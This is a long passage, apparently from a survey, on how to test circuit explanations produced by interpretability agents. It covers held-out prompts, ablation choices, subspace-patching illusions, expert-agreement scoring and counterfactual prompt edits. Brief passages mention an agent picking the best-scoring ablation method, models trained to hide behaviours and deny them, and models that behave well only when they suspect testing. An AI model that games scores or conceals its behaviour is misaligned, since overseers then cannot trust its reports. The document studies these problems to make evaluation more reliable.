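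The surrounding signals can determine which circuit looks more faithful, and sometimes very few are enough. At the smallest size, the median successful restoration changed 17 connections.

The experiment is less convincing as evidence that distortion systematically favours worse circuits. Restoring every outside signal would make both circuits reproduce the full model exactly, so their scores would tie. Restoring most of the signals therefore brings the scores closer together and makes their order easier to flip. With 50 attempts per pair, some flips would probably occur whatever caused the original misranking. A good control would be to run the same search on pairs that $F$ ranked correctly and count how often the search produced a wrong ranking. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls.

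Restoration worked in 49 of the 50 pairs where $F$ and $Q$ both came from runs with donor activations. In these pairs, the circuits were subject to the same kind of distortion under both scores, so distortion can't be the whole reason that the scores disagreed. The different scoring rules, or the particular prompts and donors, must have contributed too.

The small restorations show why a claim can't be tested on the data that produced it. At the largest size, 92 pairs had a restoration that worked on the validation prompts, and all 92 held up on the test prompts. At the smallest size, 72 pairs had one that worked on the validation prompts, but only 60 held up on the test prompts. The other 12 fit the prompts that Geng and colleagues used to search for them.

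More held-out prompts would therefore fix part of the problem. They could show whether a gap of two answers in 300 is real, and they would expose restorations that worked by luck. They would not reduce context distortion, because every new prompt would go through the same mixture of signals. A tester can reduce the distortion by patching one or two components and leaving the rest of the model intact, as in the test of frac_prevs, which changed a single mark. But such small patches give little evidence about whether the circuit is complete, which is the main reason to run a circuit alone.

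### The choice of ablation is part of the claim

Geng and colleagues got very different results with donor activations than with zeros. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024) had already found that much smaller changes in method can matter. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same ablation method. They then rescored the published circuit for the Mary-and-John task.

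The researchers who found that circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when they replaced whole components with averages at particular token positions. Replacing individual edges instead raised the score, with a median well above 100%. Using donor activations rather than averages lowered the score, as did making replacements at every token position. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave a much higher figure than averaging the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues point out that if the original researchers had seen some of these scores, they would have been far less confident in their circuit and might have included different edges.

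The best explanation comes from a small model that computes the same running fraction as frac_prevs. An edge runs straight from the input to the head that does the averaging, and the head uses that edge only to get each token's position. If the tester replaces the edge's signal with zeros, the head loses the positions, so the edge has to be in the circuit. If the tester takes the signal from a donor prompt instead, nothing changes, because each position has the same code in every prompt, so the edge can be left out. Both results are valid, because working out the positions is part of the task only when the tester uses zeros.

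This also explains why ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' search method, did better with zeros than with donor activations. They had compared its output with circuits that were correct for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead compared against the circuits that are correct for donor activations, ACDC and two other search methods recovered them perfectly.

Testing more held-out prompts can't settle whether the edge belongs in the circuit, since every prompt gives the same two answers. The claim should specify whether to test with zeros or averages. If the circuit for the Mary-and-John task is supposed to include whatever makes the model produce a name, the tester should use zeros. If the claim covers only how the model chooses between names, assuming it produces one, averages are appropriate. If a circuit passes one test and fails the other, the claim may be too vague.

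Sometimes the claim about a circuit determines how to test it. A claim about edges, for example, calls for ablating edges. But Miller and colleagues say that many other choices often have no clearly correct option. An agent that can try several reasonable methods and report the best score gets extra chances to pass, just as it would by trying several hypotheses. The tester should therefore choose the ablation method before seeing any results.

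Held-out data help more with another problem that Miller and colleagues found. Even with the method fixed, the circuit's score varied a lot between prompts, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A respectable-looking average can combine scores far above 100% on some prompts with scores below zero on others. Testing more prompts would reveal that spread, provided the tester checks each prediction separately so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

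### Patching through a dormant pathway

A claim can also concern a direction inside a component. To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, an experimenter changes only the part of the activation $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h + \big((h_{\text{donor}} - h)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace of a model's activations can produce the predicted output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

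The toy example is a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals $x$. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

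Now suppose an agent claims that the network carries $x$ along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a direction that leaves out the third unit altogether. The tester runs the network on 1, with 5 as the donor. The hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$ for the original input and $(5, 0, 5)$ for the donor, so patching along $v$ gives

$$h' = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5.$$

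For any input $x$ and donor $x'$, the patch adds $(x'-x)/2$ to the second unit, so the output becomes $x + 2(x'-x)/2 = x'$, as the claim predicts. The false claim passes on every pair of inputs, so no held-out set could show that it is false.

The direction works because it combines a unit that varies without affecting the output with one that affects the output but never varies. The patch takes the difference in the first unit's value between the two inputs and adds it to the second unit. The tester can expose the problem by replacing the first two units completely with their donor values, which makes the hidden values $(5, 0, 1)$ and leaves the output at 1.

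Researchers could easily find such a direction by accident, because they often train directions by gradient descent to produce the output they want, and that training rewards any direction that produces it. Makelov and colleagues argue that when two components pass information to each other, any MLP layer between them probably contains such a misleading direction.

The developers of distributed alignment search, the best-known training method, were among those who objected. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary in some directions that don't affect later layers, and that finding an effect through such a direction is a discovery about the network's geometry. They also show that the check Makelov and colleagues used can flag a correct direction as suspicious.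 The check repeats the patch using only the part of the direction that affects later layers, and flags the direction if most of the effect disappears. In the toy network, the third unit is certainly the correct direction, and patching it changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching only the part that affects the output gives 1.8, so the correct direction fails the check.

The algebra is right, but it mainly shows that the check is unreliable. The direction through the first two units would still mislead anyone who deleted both units to stop the network from copying, because the copying would continue unchanged.

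Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on the evidence from real models. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP layer that was supposed to carry the order of the two names. Patching it reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, but changed the answer to the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Patching a direction in the residual stream gave the predicted name in about 70% of cases. A held-out test that required the predicted name would therefore have rejected the MLP direction, though a test that required only a shift towards that name might well have passed it.

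Makelov and colleagues also studied how a model recalls facts, training each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only produce the second fact's answer, and they would expect it to fail on other facts. More held-out data would solve this problem.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the logit difference fell by 46.7% when Makelov and colleagues patched the single direction, but rose by 8% when they patched the whole MLP layer. That mismatch is a useful warning sign, as in the toy network. But a tester can't reject a direction on that basis alone, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated as genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location. Checking for unnaturally large changes won't work either, because patching one direction never changes the activation by more than patching the whole activation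 would.

A tester checking an agent's claim about a single direction should require exact outputs on unseen prompts and also patch the whole component. If patching the direction and patching the component give different results, the direction may still be real, but the agent needs other evidence, such as which earlier components write to the direction and which later ones use it.

### Several explanations can fit every test

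In the toy network, two directions passed every test of whether they carried $x$. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity systematically. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn a few true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

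Testing on more inputs can't help much here, because a Boolean function of three variables has only eight possible inputs, and a tester soon runs out of unseen ones.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Someone could claim that the MLP in frac_prevs marks every letter that is *not* an "x", that the head averages those marks, and that a last step subtracts the average from one. Since

$$1 - \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}(1 - z_i) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i,$$

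this claim gives the same prediction as the true one for every sequence and every mark copied from a donor. The two claims name the same components and would lead to the same edits, so it hardly matters which one people believe.

Other cases are worse. Imagine a model with two heads that both copy the right name, where either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only the first head reproduces the behaviour on every prompt, and so does a circuit with only the second. If someone trusted the first circuit and removed its head to stop the behaviour, the model would carry on as before. No collection of new prompts would have warned them as long as the tester only ever ran the circuits alone. Removing the first head from the intact model would have, because the behaviour would have survived. (Real models sometimes have backup components that make this test harder to interpret.)

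Two claims about a circuit may agree on every patch in a test but disagree when a developer later deletes a component or retrains the model. A defender of held-out tests can reply that predicting the network's behaviour doesn't require the one true explanation, and that either claim will do if both agree on every intervention anyone will ever make. But a tester can try only some of those interventions, so the test can't show that the claims agree on the rest.

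It is also unclear how far the results from tiny networks apply to language models. A large model has many more places where a second explanation might fit, but it also has many more inputs and components on which rival explanations could differ, which gives a tester more opportunities to separate them. Méloux and colleagues point to an approach that requires several complementary criteria, which makes sense if each criterion rules out rivals that the others do not.

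*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states formally that even exact agreement between a simple model and a network under every pair of corresponding interventions doesn't settle where in the network each of the simple model's variables is. To settle it, researchers have to require that each concept have its own block of coordinates and that changing the block correspond to changing the concept. An agent proposing a circuit therefore has to name the location of each step in advance, so that the tester can patch only that location.

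### A flexible translation can make any claim fit

To test a claim about concepts rather than whole components, a tester needs a way to map the concepts to activations. Causal abstraction is a theory of when that mapping is correct. Under the theory, a simple algorithm correctly describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for interpretability, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about models.

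The theory doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without such a limit, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

If every input produces a different activation, a powerful enough translation can work out the input from the activation and carry out the algorithm's steps itself. To "change a variable", it calculates what the algorithm would output and substitutes an activation that makes the network give that output. The predictions are then correct because the translation performs the computation that the claim attributes to the network.

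Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, which assumes that models store concepts as directions. Sutter and colleagues think the test's ability to reject wrong circuits may depend mostly on that assumption. Without it, researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a translation to accept for a better match, but keeping it may cause them to miss concepts that a model stores in some other form.

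*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear translations can link unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for, and that more flexible translations make this more likely. In its experiment on grammatical agreement, a flexible translation made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper recommends harder tasks, along with more flexible translations where simple ones fail, rather than always choosing the simplest translation. It also warns that finding a false feature doesn't prove that the real one is absent.

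Held-out prompts help detect a translation that has only memorized its training examples. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable translation exists, but an agent would still have to learn one from limited data, and what it learns might fail on new prompts. If the learned translation generalizes, more prompts from the same source won't reveal that the translation, rather than the network, is performing the computation.

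This objection has little force against many of the claims agents currently make. Khan and colleagues and Haklay and colleagues studied agents that explain whole heads and MLPs, so a tester can copy the whole activation from a donor without a learned translation. The objection matters much more when an agent is allowed to train its own directions or translations. The agent should then have to submit the trained translation with the claim, so that it can't adjust either later. The tester should also use the same training procedure on a claim known to be false. If that claim passes too, the first result reflects the translation more than the model.

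## The case for other grounds of acceptance

Because some wrong circuits can pass an intervention test, researchers have looked for other ways to judge an agent's explanation. They can compare it with what human experts wrote about the same circuit, or check whether components that supposedly do the same job are interchangeable. They can also test how well someone can predict the model's behaviour from its prompts and responses alone.

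### Agreement with published explanations

The argument for relying on expert agreement is that it gives an agent a track record. Researchers put a lot of work into the best-known circuits and described what each part does, and a faithfulness score can't check those descriptions. If an agent arrives at the same descriptions for one circuit after another, it seems reasonable to trust its description of a circuit that nobody has studied. Researchers in other fields already evaluate agents this way, for instance by asking them to replicate astrophysics papers.

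Haklay and colleagues tried this with six published analyses. Two cover the Mary-and-John task in different models, and the others cover completing a year, forming an acronym, recalling an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box. Their agent described each component separately, and Claude Opus 4.1 then grouped components with similar descriptions. GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. A match counted as correct if GPT-5 chose the description that the original researchers had given to that component.

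The agent made 6,382 tool calls. Its descriptions often matched the published ones, but not consistently. Haklay and colleagues compared it with a one-shot baseline, in which Claude Opus 4.1 described each component in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results. The baseline did about as well as the agent.

This scoring method could hardly have rewarded the agent's experiments, though they may have been wasted effort anyway. The agent tested one head from the Mary-and-John circuit on new prompts and concluded that it picks out human recipients but fails for companies. GPT-5's only option was to match that description to one of six published ones, so the extra detail earned no credit, whether or not it was correct. The year circuit has only two published descriptions to match against, one for all the heads and one for all the MLPs. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes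 evaluating how interpretability research was carried out as well as its final account, which would give some credit for good experiments.

The published descriptions are also an unreliable answer key, so an agent could lose points for describing a head accurately. Besides the "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M, some labels in the box-tracking circuit are doubtful. Researchers had labelled 40 heads in Llama-7B "value fetchers", meaning that they find the object in the box the prompt asks about and copy it to the end. Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 prompts. By their figures, 28 of the 40 attended most to the right object less than half the time. Head 24.5 did so on 17% of prompts, and on 66% its output pointed most strongly to one of the wrong objects.

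### Memory, guesswork and the noise test

An agent may also agree with the experts because their paper was in its training data. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 an example of the Mary-and-John task and asked it to describe the circuit, without letting it run experiments or search the web. It named the original paper and listed heads by layer and number. Its lists of the main name-copying heads and the induction heads matched the published ones. It also named all three heads that detect the repeated name, but wrongly included two others. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

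The agent's ordinary output gave little sign of this. It didn't say it recognized the task, it mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and it made mistakes even though it knew the published answer. Khan and colleagues cite this vulnerability to memorization in describing the study, and it is one reason to prefer benchmarks built from models with known circuits.

Claude can also do well by guessing. It said it didn't recognize the box-tracking circuit, but it often proposed an algorithm broadly like the published one. Researchers commonly report only a few kinds of head, so a model trained on the field's papers can guess a plausible set of roles from the task alone.

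To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its experiments on the Mary-and-John circuit. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed them with the originals:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}.$$

The accuracy of both the agent and the one-shot baseline hardly changed at lower noise levels, but got much worse once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. If Claude were reciting the paper, its accuracy should have stayed the same even at $\alpha = 1$, where the results contain only noise.

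This could mean that the agent filled the gaps from memory, but the pattern may also have been easy to see despite the noise. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the correct name. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent sees about 40% on that name and typically another 40% on some random token. Over ten prompts, the random token keeps changing while the correct name shows up every time, so a careful reader could still work out what the head does.

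The drop at high noise doesn't rule out memory either. The agent had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may have followed bad results over a correct memory. With good results, memory could still have helped it choose between interpretations. Haklay and colleagues conclude only that memorization alone can't explain the agent's performance, which seems right.

A held-out intervention would make the source of the claim much less important. A description that the agent remembered or guessed can still be true, and if so it should predict what happens when a tester patches the component on new prompts. If head 24.5 fetches the object in the requested box, then patching in its activation from a prompt where that box holds a different object should make that other object more likely. The test would also catch mistakes that the agent copied from the experts. Agreement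 with experts can't provide this check, and a new circuit has no published descriptions to agree with.

### Swapping heads that should be interchangeable

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that doesn't need an answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights shouldn't change the model's output much. Anyone can therefore check an agent's grouping of heads by function on the model itself, without deciding whose description is correct.

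An attention head has two sets of weights that can be exchanged separately. The query and key weights (KQ) determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it writes to the residual stream. For every pair of heads in a circuit, Haklay and colleagues exchanged the KQ weights, ran the model on 40 prompts, and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Then they did the same with the OV weights. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is the average of the two effects:

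$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if the exchange leaves the predictions unchanged.

A silhouette score then measures how well a proposed grouping fits these distances. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

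$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. If a head is at an average distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.2 from the nearest other group, it scores 0.5. If the distances are the other way round, it scores −0.5. The maximum is 1.

Haklay and colleagues scored the published groupings, the agent's groupings, and random groupings with similar group sizes. The agent produced fifteen groupings for each circuit.

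| Circuit | Random | Published | Agent, average | Agent, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groupings were better than random on every circuit, but worse on average than the published ones. The one-shot baseline's averages were again similar to the agent's. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published grouping. The exception was Pythia-160M, where there was almost no relationship.

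None of the scores is high in absolute terms. The published grouping for object colours gets 0.02, so its heads are hardly closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Either the researchers grouped those heads badly or exchanging weights is a poor measure of shared function in that circuit, and the score doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

The agent's best groupings beat the published ones on three circuits, but they were chosen from fifteen by the same score. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose between runs, which is sensible when there is no answer key. Once the score has been used to choose a grouping, however, it is discovery data, and a tester who wanted independent evidence for that grouping would need to repeat the exchanges on new prompts.

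The test also has a blind spot. Suppose two heads in the same layer attend to the same positions with weights $A$, and their OV weights write $W_1$ and $W_2$. The layer adds their outputs together, so exchanging the OV weights changes nothing:

$$A W_1 + A W_2 = A W_2 + A W_1.$$

Exchanging the KQ weights changes nothing either, because the two attention patterns are the same. The distance is therefore zero even if one head raises a name's score and the other lowers it. The Mary-and-John circuit has a similar pair in one layer, where head 10.0 promotes the name it attends to and head 10.7 suppresses it. The test did place head 10.0 closer to the other promoting heads than to the other groups, so the attention patterns of these two heads probably differ enough to tell them apart. That may not be true of other pairs.

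A more basic limit is that the silhouette score doesn't depend on the agent's descriptions. If an agent correctly grouped the three main name-copying heads but described them as detecting punctuation, the score would be the same. The test can support a claim that certain heads share a function, but it can't show what that function is. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and say it doesn't solve all the problems they found.

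Exchanging weights is an intervention, so it would fit easily into a held-out test. The agent would submit its groups, and the tester would check on unseen prompts whether exchanges within a group do less damage than exchanges between groups. To test the descriptions, the tester would also need interventions whose results depend on whether the descriptions are correct. If the three heads copy names, patching them from a donor prompt with a different name should make that name more likely, and changing the donor's punctuation should have no effect.

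### Predicting behaviour without opening the model

Many people who want an explanation of a model care only about why it made a mistake and when it will make it again, not about which attention head does what. They can often find out by editing the prompt and running the model again. This leaves the model intact, so it avoids the problems with ablation methods and context distortion.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) presents an automated version of this called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), developed in the Anthropic Fellows Program. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. A language model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses, and an investigating agent edits the prompt in different ways to find the cause. The target model produces another 30 responses for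 each edit, and a classifier counts how many show the behaviour. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. It still appeared about 57% of the time when they were renamed "upper" and "lower", and removing the rest of the script made no real difference. Gemma was evidently relying on the meaning of the parameter names.

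Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to evaluate interpretability tools. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. After they removed vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

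In some runs, the predicting model could also use one of three tools to read Gemma's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder is trained to describe them in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features with short descriptions. The table shows each predictor's AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one (guessing would score 0.5).

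| Predicting model | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same null result with Qwen3-8B as the target model, and with more tool calls or different numbers of token positions. Restoring the claims they had filtered out didn't change the result either.

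The tools did influence the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude was more likely to say that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting in another tool's description. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Claude wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

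The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 effective edits they examined. The predictor had to infer the cause from concepts that appeared near each other, much as it could from the conversation.

### Whether CHIVE undercuts circuit claims

This result counts against those three tools, at least for this use. It is much weaker evidence about circuit claims, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching, reasoning that a predictor that could intervene could approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also suggest that activations alone may not be enough to answer causal questions, which may require access to the model's weights or circuits. In a post about the work, they recommend treating causal claims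 based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence" and ideally checking them by modifying the prompt or the activations, which is close to the argument for a held-out test.

The result still challenges the assumption that looking inside a model must help. A predictor that read only the conversation did fairly well, and a circuit claim that adds nothing to such predictions isn't useful for making them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) offer some further support for behavioural methods. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and to deny them when asked. The most effective tools for their investigating agent used other models to generate varied prompts for the target.

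Behavioural methods had an advantage in CHIVE, however, because every correct answer came from editing a prompt. Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, called CHIVE a fair test in a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, and said the result had lowered his opinion of the interpretability tools. But he expects interpretability to be most useful where good prompt edits are hard to make. One example is checking whether a model avoids serious harm only because it suspects it is being tested. To check this from behaviour alone, researchers would have to build a convincing scenario in which the model could do serious harm, which is difficult.

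There is also evidence that causal information from inside a model can improve predictions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly. For the Mary-and-John task, the relevant variable is whether the answer is the first or second name. They took the activations that carry this variable on a new prompt and patched them into runs on prompts the model had already answered correctly. If the output switched to the name in the corresponding position, they predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly.

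On prompts with the names in a different language, this method reached an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the best score based on the model's confidence. Across five tasks with two kinds of unfamiliar prompt each, it was the best method in eight of ten cases. It isn't directly comparable to CHIVE because it predicts whether the model is correct rather than the effect of an edit, and it intervenes on the model to do so. It worked less well where researchers knew little about the mechanism. On ordinary multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the model's confidence predicted correctness slightly better.

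In the same experiments, some early-layer activations responded to patching almost exactly as predicted but were poor guides to whether the answer was correct. This is probably because the model computes those variables whether or not its final answer is right. So a claim can pass an intervention test and still do little to predict mistakes. A developer who wants those predictions should test them separately.

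Someone who only needs to know which prompts cause Gemma's mistake about randomNum can stop at the prompt edits, without any circuit claim. If an agent claims that a particular head makes Gemma read "max" as an upper limit, prompt edits alone can't confirm it, because they would produce the same responses if another head were responsible. But the edited prompts are good donors for a patching test. A tester could take new scripts that trigger the mistake, rename the parameters in a copy of each, and patch the head's activations from the copy into the original. If the agent is right, Gemma will then give the correct range more often, and patching a different head in the same layer won't have this effect.

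## Which unseen inputs and interventions the test must cover

The proposed test of Gemma's mistake would use new scripts, but a script can be new in several ways. The tester could change only the numbers passed to randomNum, rewrite the function in another programming language, or search for scripts on which the agent's claim is likely to fail. The tester could also pick donors unlike any the agent used, or switch to a kind of intervention the agent never tried. Tests further from the discovery data can expose more mistakes, but they also make it easier to argue that the claim was never meant to apply to such inputs or interventions.

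### New prompts from the same template

The smallest step beyond the discovery prompts is to keep their template and fill it with new words, such as different names in the Mary-and-John sentence. This catches parts of a claim that fit accidents of the discovery prompts, and there can be many of them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran the same discovery method on separate halves of a dataset. The two resulting circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58, meaning that 58% of the edges in either circuit were in both. Two random circuits of that size would share about 3%.

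A circuit can have a good average score on new prompts and still fail badly on a few of them. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures by running three published circuits on a million pairs of prompts and donors each. They measured how far each circuit's next-token distribution diverged from the full model's. For the Mary-and-John circuit, with donors that mentioned the same place and object as the prompt, the average divergence was 0.59, the 95th percentile was 1.65, and the maximum was 8.83. In one bad case, the prompt describes Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". GPT-2 Small's top answer is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob", with a logit more than 6 points above its next choice.

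The number of prompts needed to find failures like this depends on how rare they are. If a circuit fails on at least 5% of prompts, the chance that 59 random prompts include no failures is at most $0.95^{59}$, or about 5%. So 59 prompts without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. The same confidence takes 299 prompts without a failure for a rate below 1%, and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. A few hundred prompts therefore provide little evidence about rare failures, even if the circuit's average score is high.

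The usual faithfulness formula also works poorly on single prompts, because it divides by the gap between the model's results on the prompt and on a corrupted version, and that gap can be tiny. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice marketing exam, measuring the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The full model scored −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on the corrupted version, and the circuit scored 0.10. The formula gives a faithfulness of about 2.2, which looks like a very strong success even though the circuit favoured the right answer and the model didn't.

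Wu and Barez propose a score that treats overshooting and undershooting alike. In terms of the usual faithfulness $f$, it is

$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min(|1 - f|,\ 1),$$

where NDF stands for normalized deviation faithfulness. The marketing question gets 0. Suppose a circuit has $f = 1.6$ on half the prompts and $f = 0.4$ on the other half. Its average faithfulness is a perfect 1, but its average NDF is only 0.4. The new score still divides by the same gap, so a prompt on which the model's result barely changes under corruption can get a 0 for a small error. A tester should drop such prompts before running the circuit, or compare the answers directly.

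### New templates and wordings

Testing a claim on the same sentence with new names can't show whether the claim depends on that sentence. Rai and colleagues tested for this dependence by writing 32 versions of four tasks. The versions of a task pose the same kind of problem but differ in length, wording or the kind of word involved. For example, one version of the Mary-and-John task has three people, another is in the passive voice, and another calls the people "Person X" and "Person Y".

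For each version, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges, then tested it on 200 unseen prompts from each related version. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the one found on the target version by more than chance variation in the test prompts would explain, usually about 6 percentage points. The table combines the results for GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model couldn't do.

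| Task | Pairs of versions | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit for last-box questions scored 0.93 on them. In all three models, circuits for the version with names failed on the version with letters, and vice versa.

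The figure of 43 out of 136 pairs understates how often transfer succeeded, because a pair counts only if both directions succeed. Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded, or 63%. Three-quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so the totals mostly describe that task.

The threshold for failure may be too strict in some cases and is too lenient in others. It accounts for random variation in the test prompts but not in discovery, although two halves of one dataset produce noticeably different circuits. Some of the smaller failures might disappear if the comparison were with a second circuit found on fresh prompts from the target version. The threshold also only catches scores that are too low. In Qwen, the circuit for eight boxes counts as transferring successfully to prompts with two boxes, even though it scored 1.98, which means it produced the behaviour about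 twice as strongly as the full model.

Using many templates during discovery would help an agent pass this kind of test, but the resulting circuit might not be a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Llama using an equal mixture of addition problems and box questions. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixture circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as each single-task circuit did on its own task. About 98% of its edges were also in at least one of the single-task circuits.

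If an agent described that circuit as one procedure for both tasks, testing its faithfulness on new addition problems and new box questions wouldn't reveal the mistake. The tester would also have to check each component's role, for instance by ablating it on each kind of prompt and seeing whether it matters wherever the agent's description implies it should. Mixing tasks doesn't always produce a circuit that is faithful on both. The circuit that EAP, a cruder discovery method, found from the same mixture scored only 0.08 on boxes.

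### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that two templates can produce different circuits even when the model handles them the same way. They studied a copying task in which a model sees five random words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They tested five conditions, one for each of four word-frequency bands in the model's training data and a control that mixed all four. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

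Circuits from different bands were less alike than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band. The difference was statistically reliable but very small, and most of the variation came from rerunning the discovery. Of the edges that seemed specific to one band, only 1 to 2% appeared in all three runs.

To see whether the band-specific edges did anything special, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They added the edges specific to one band and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

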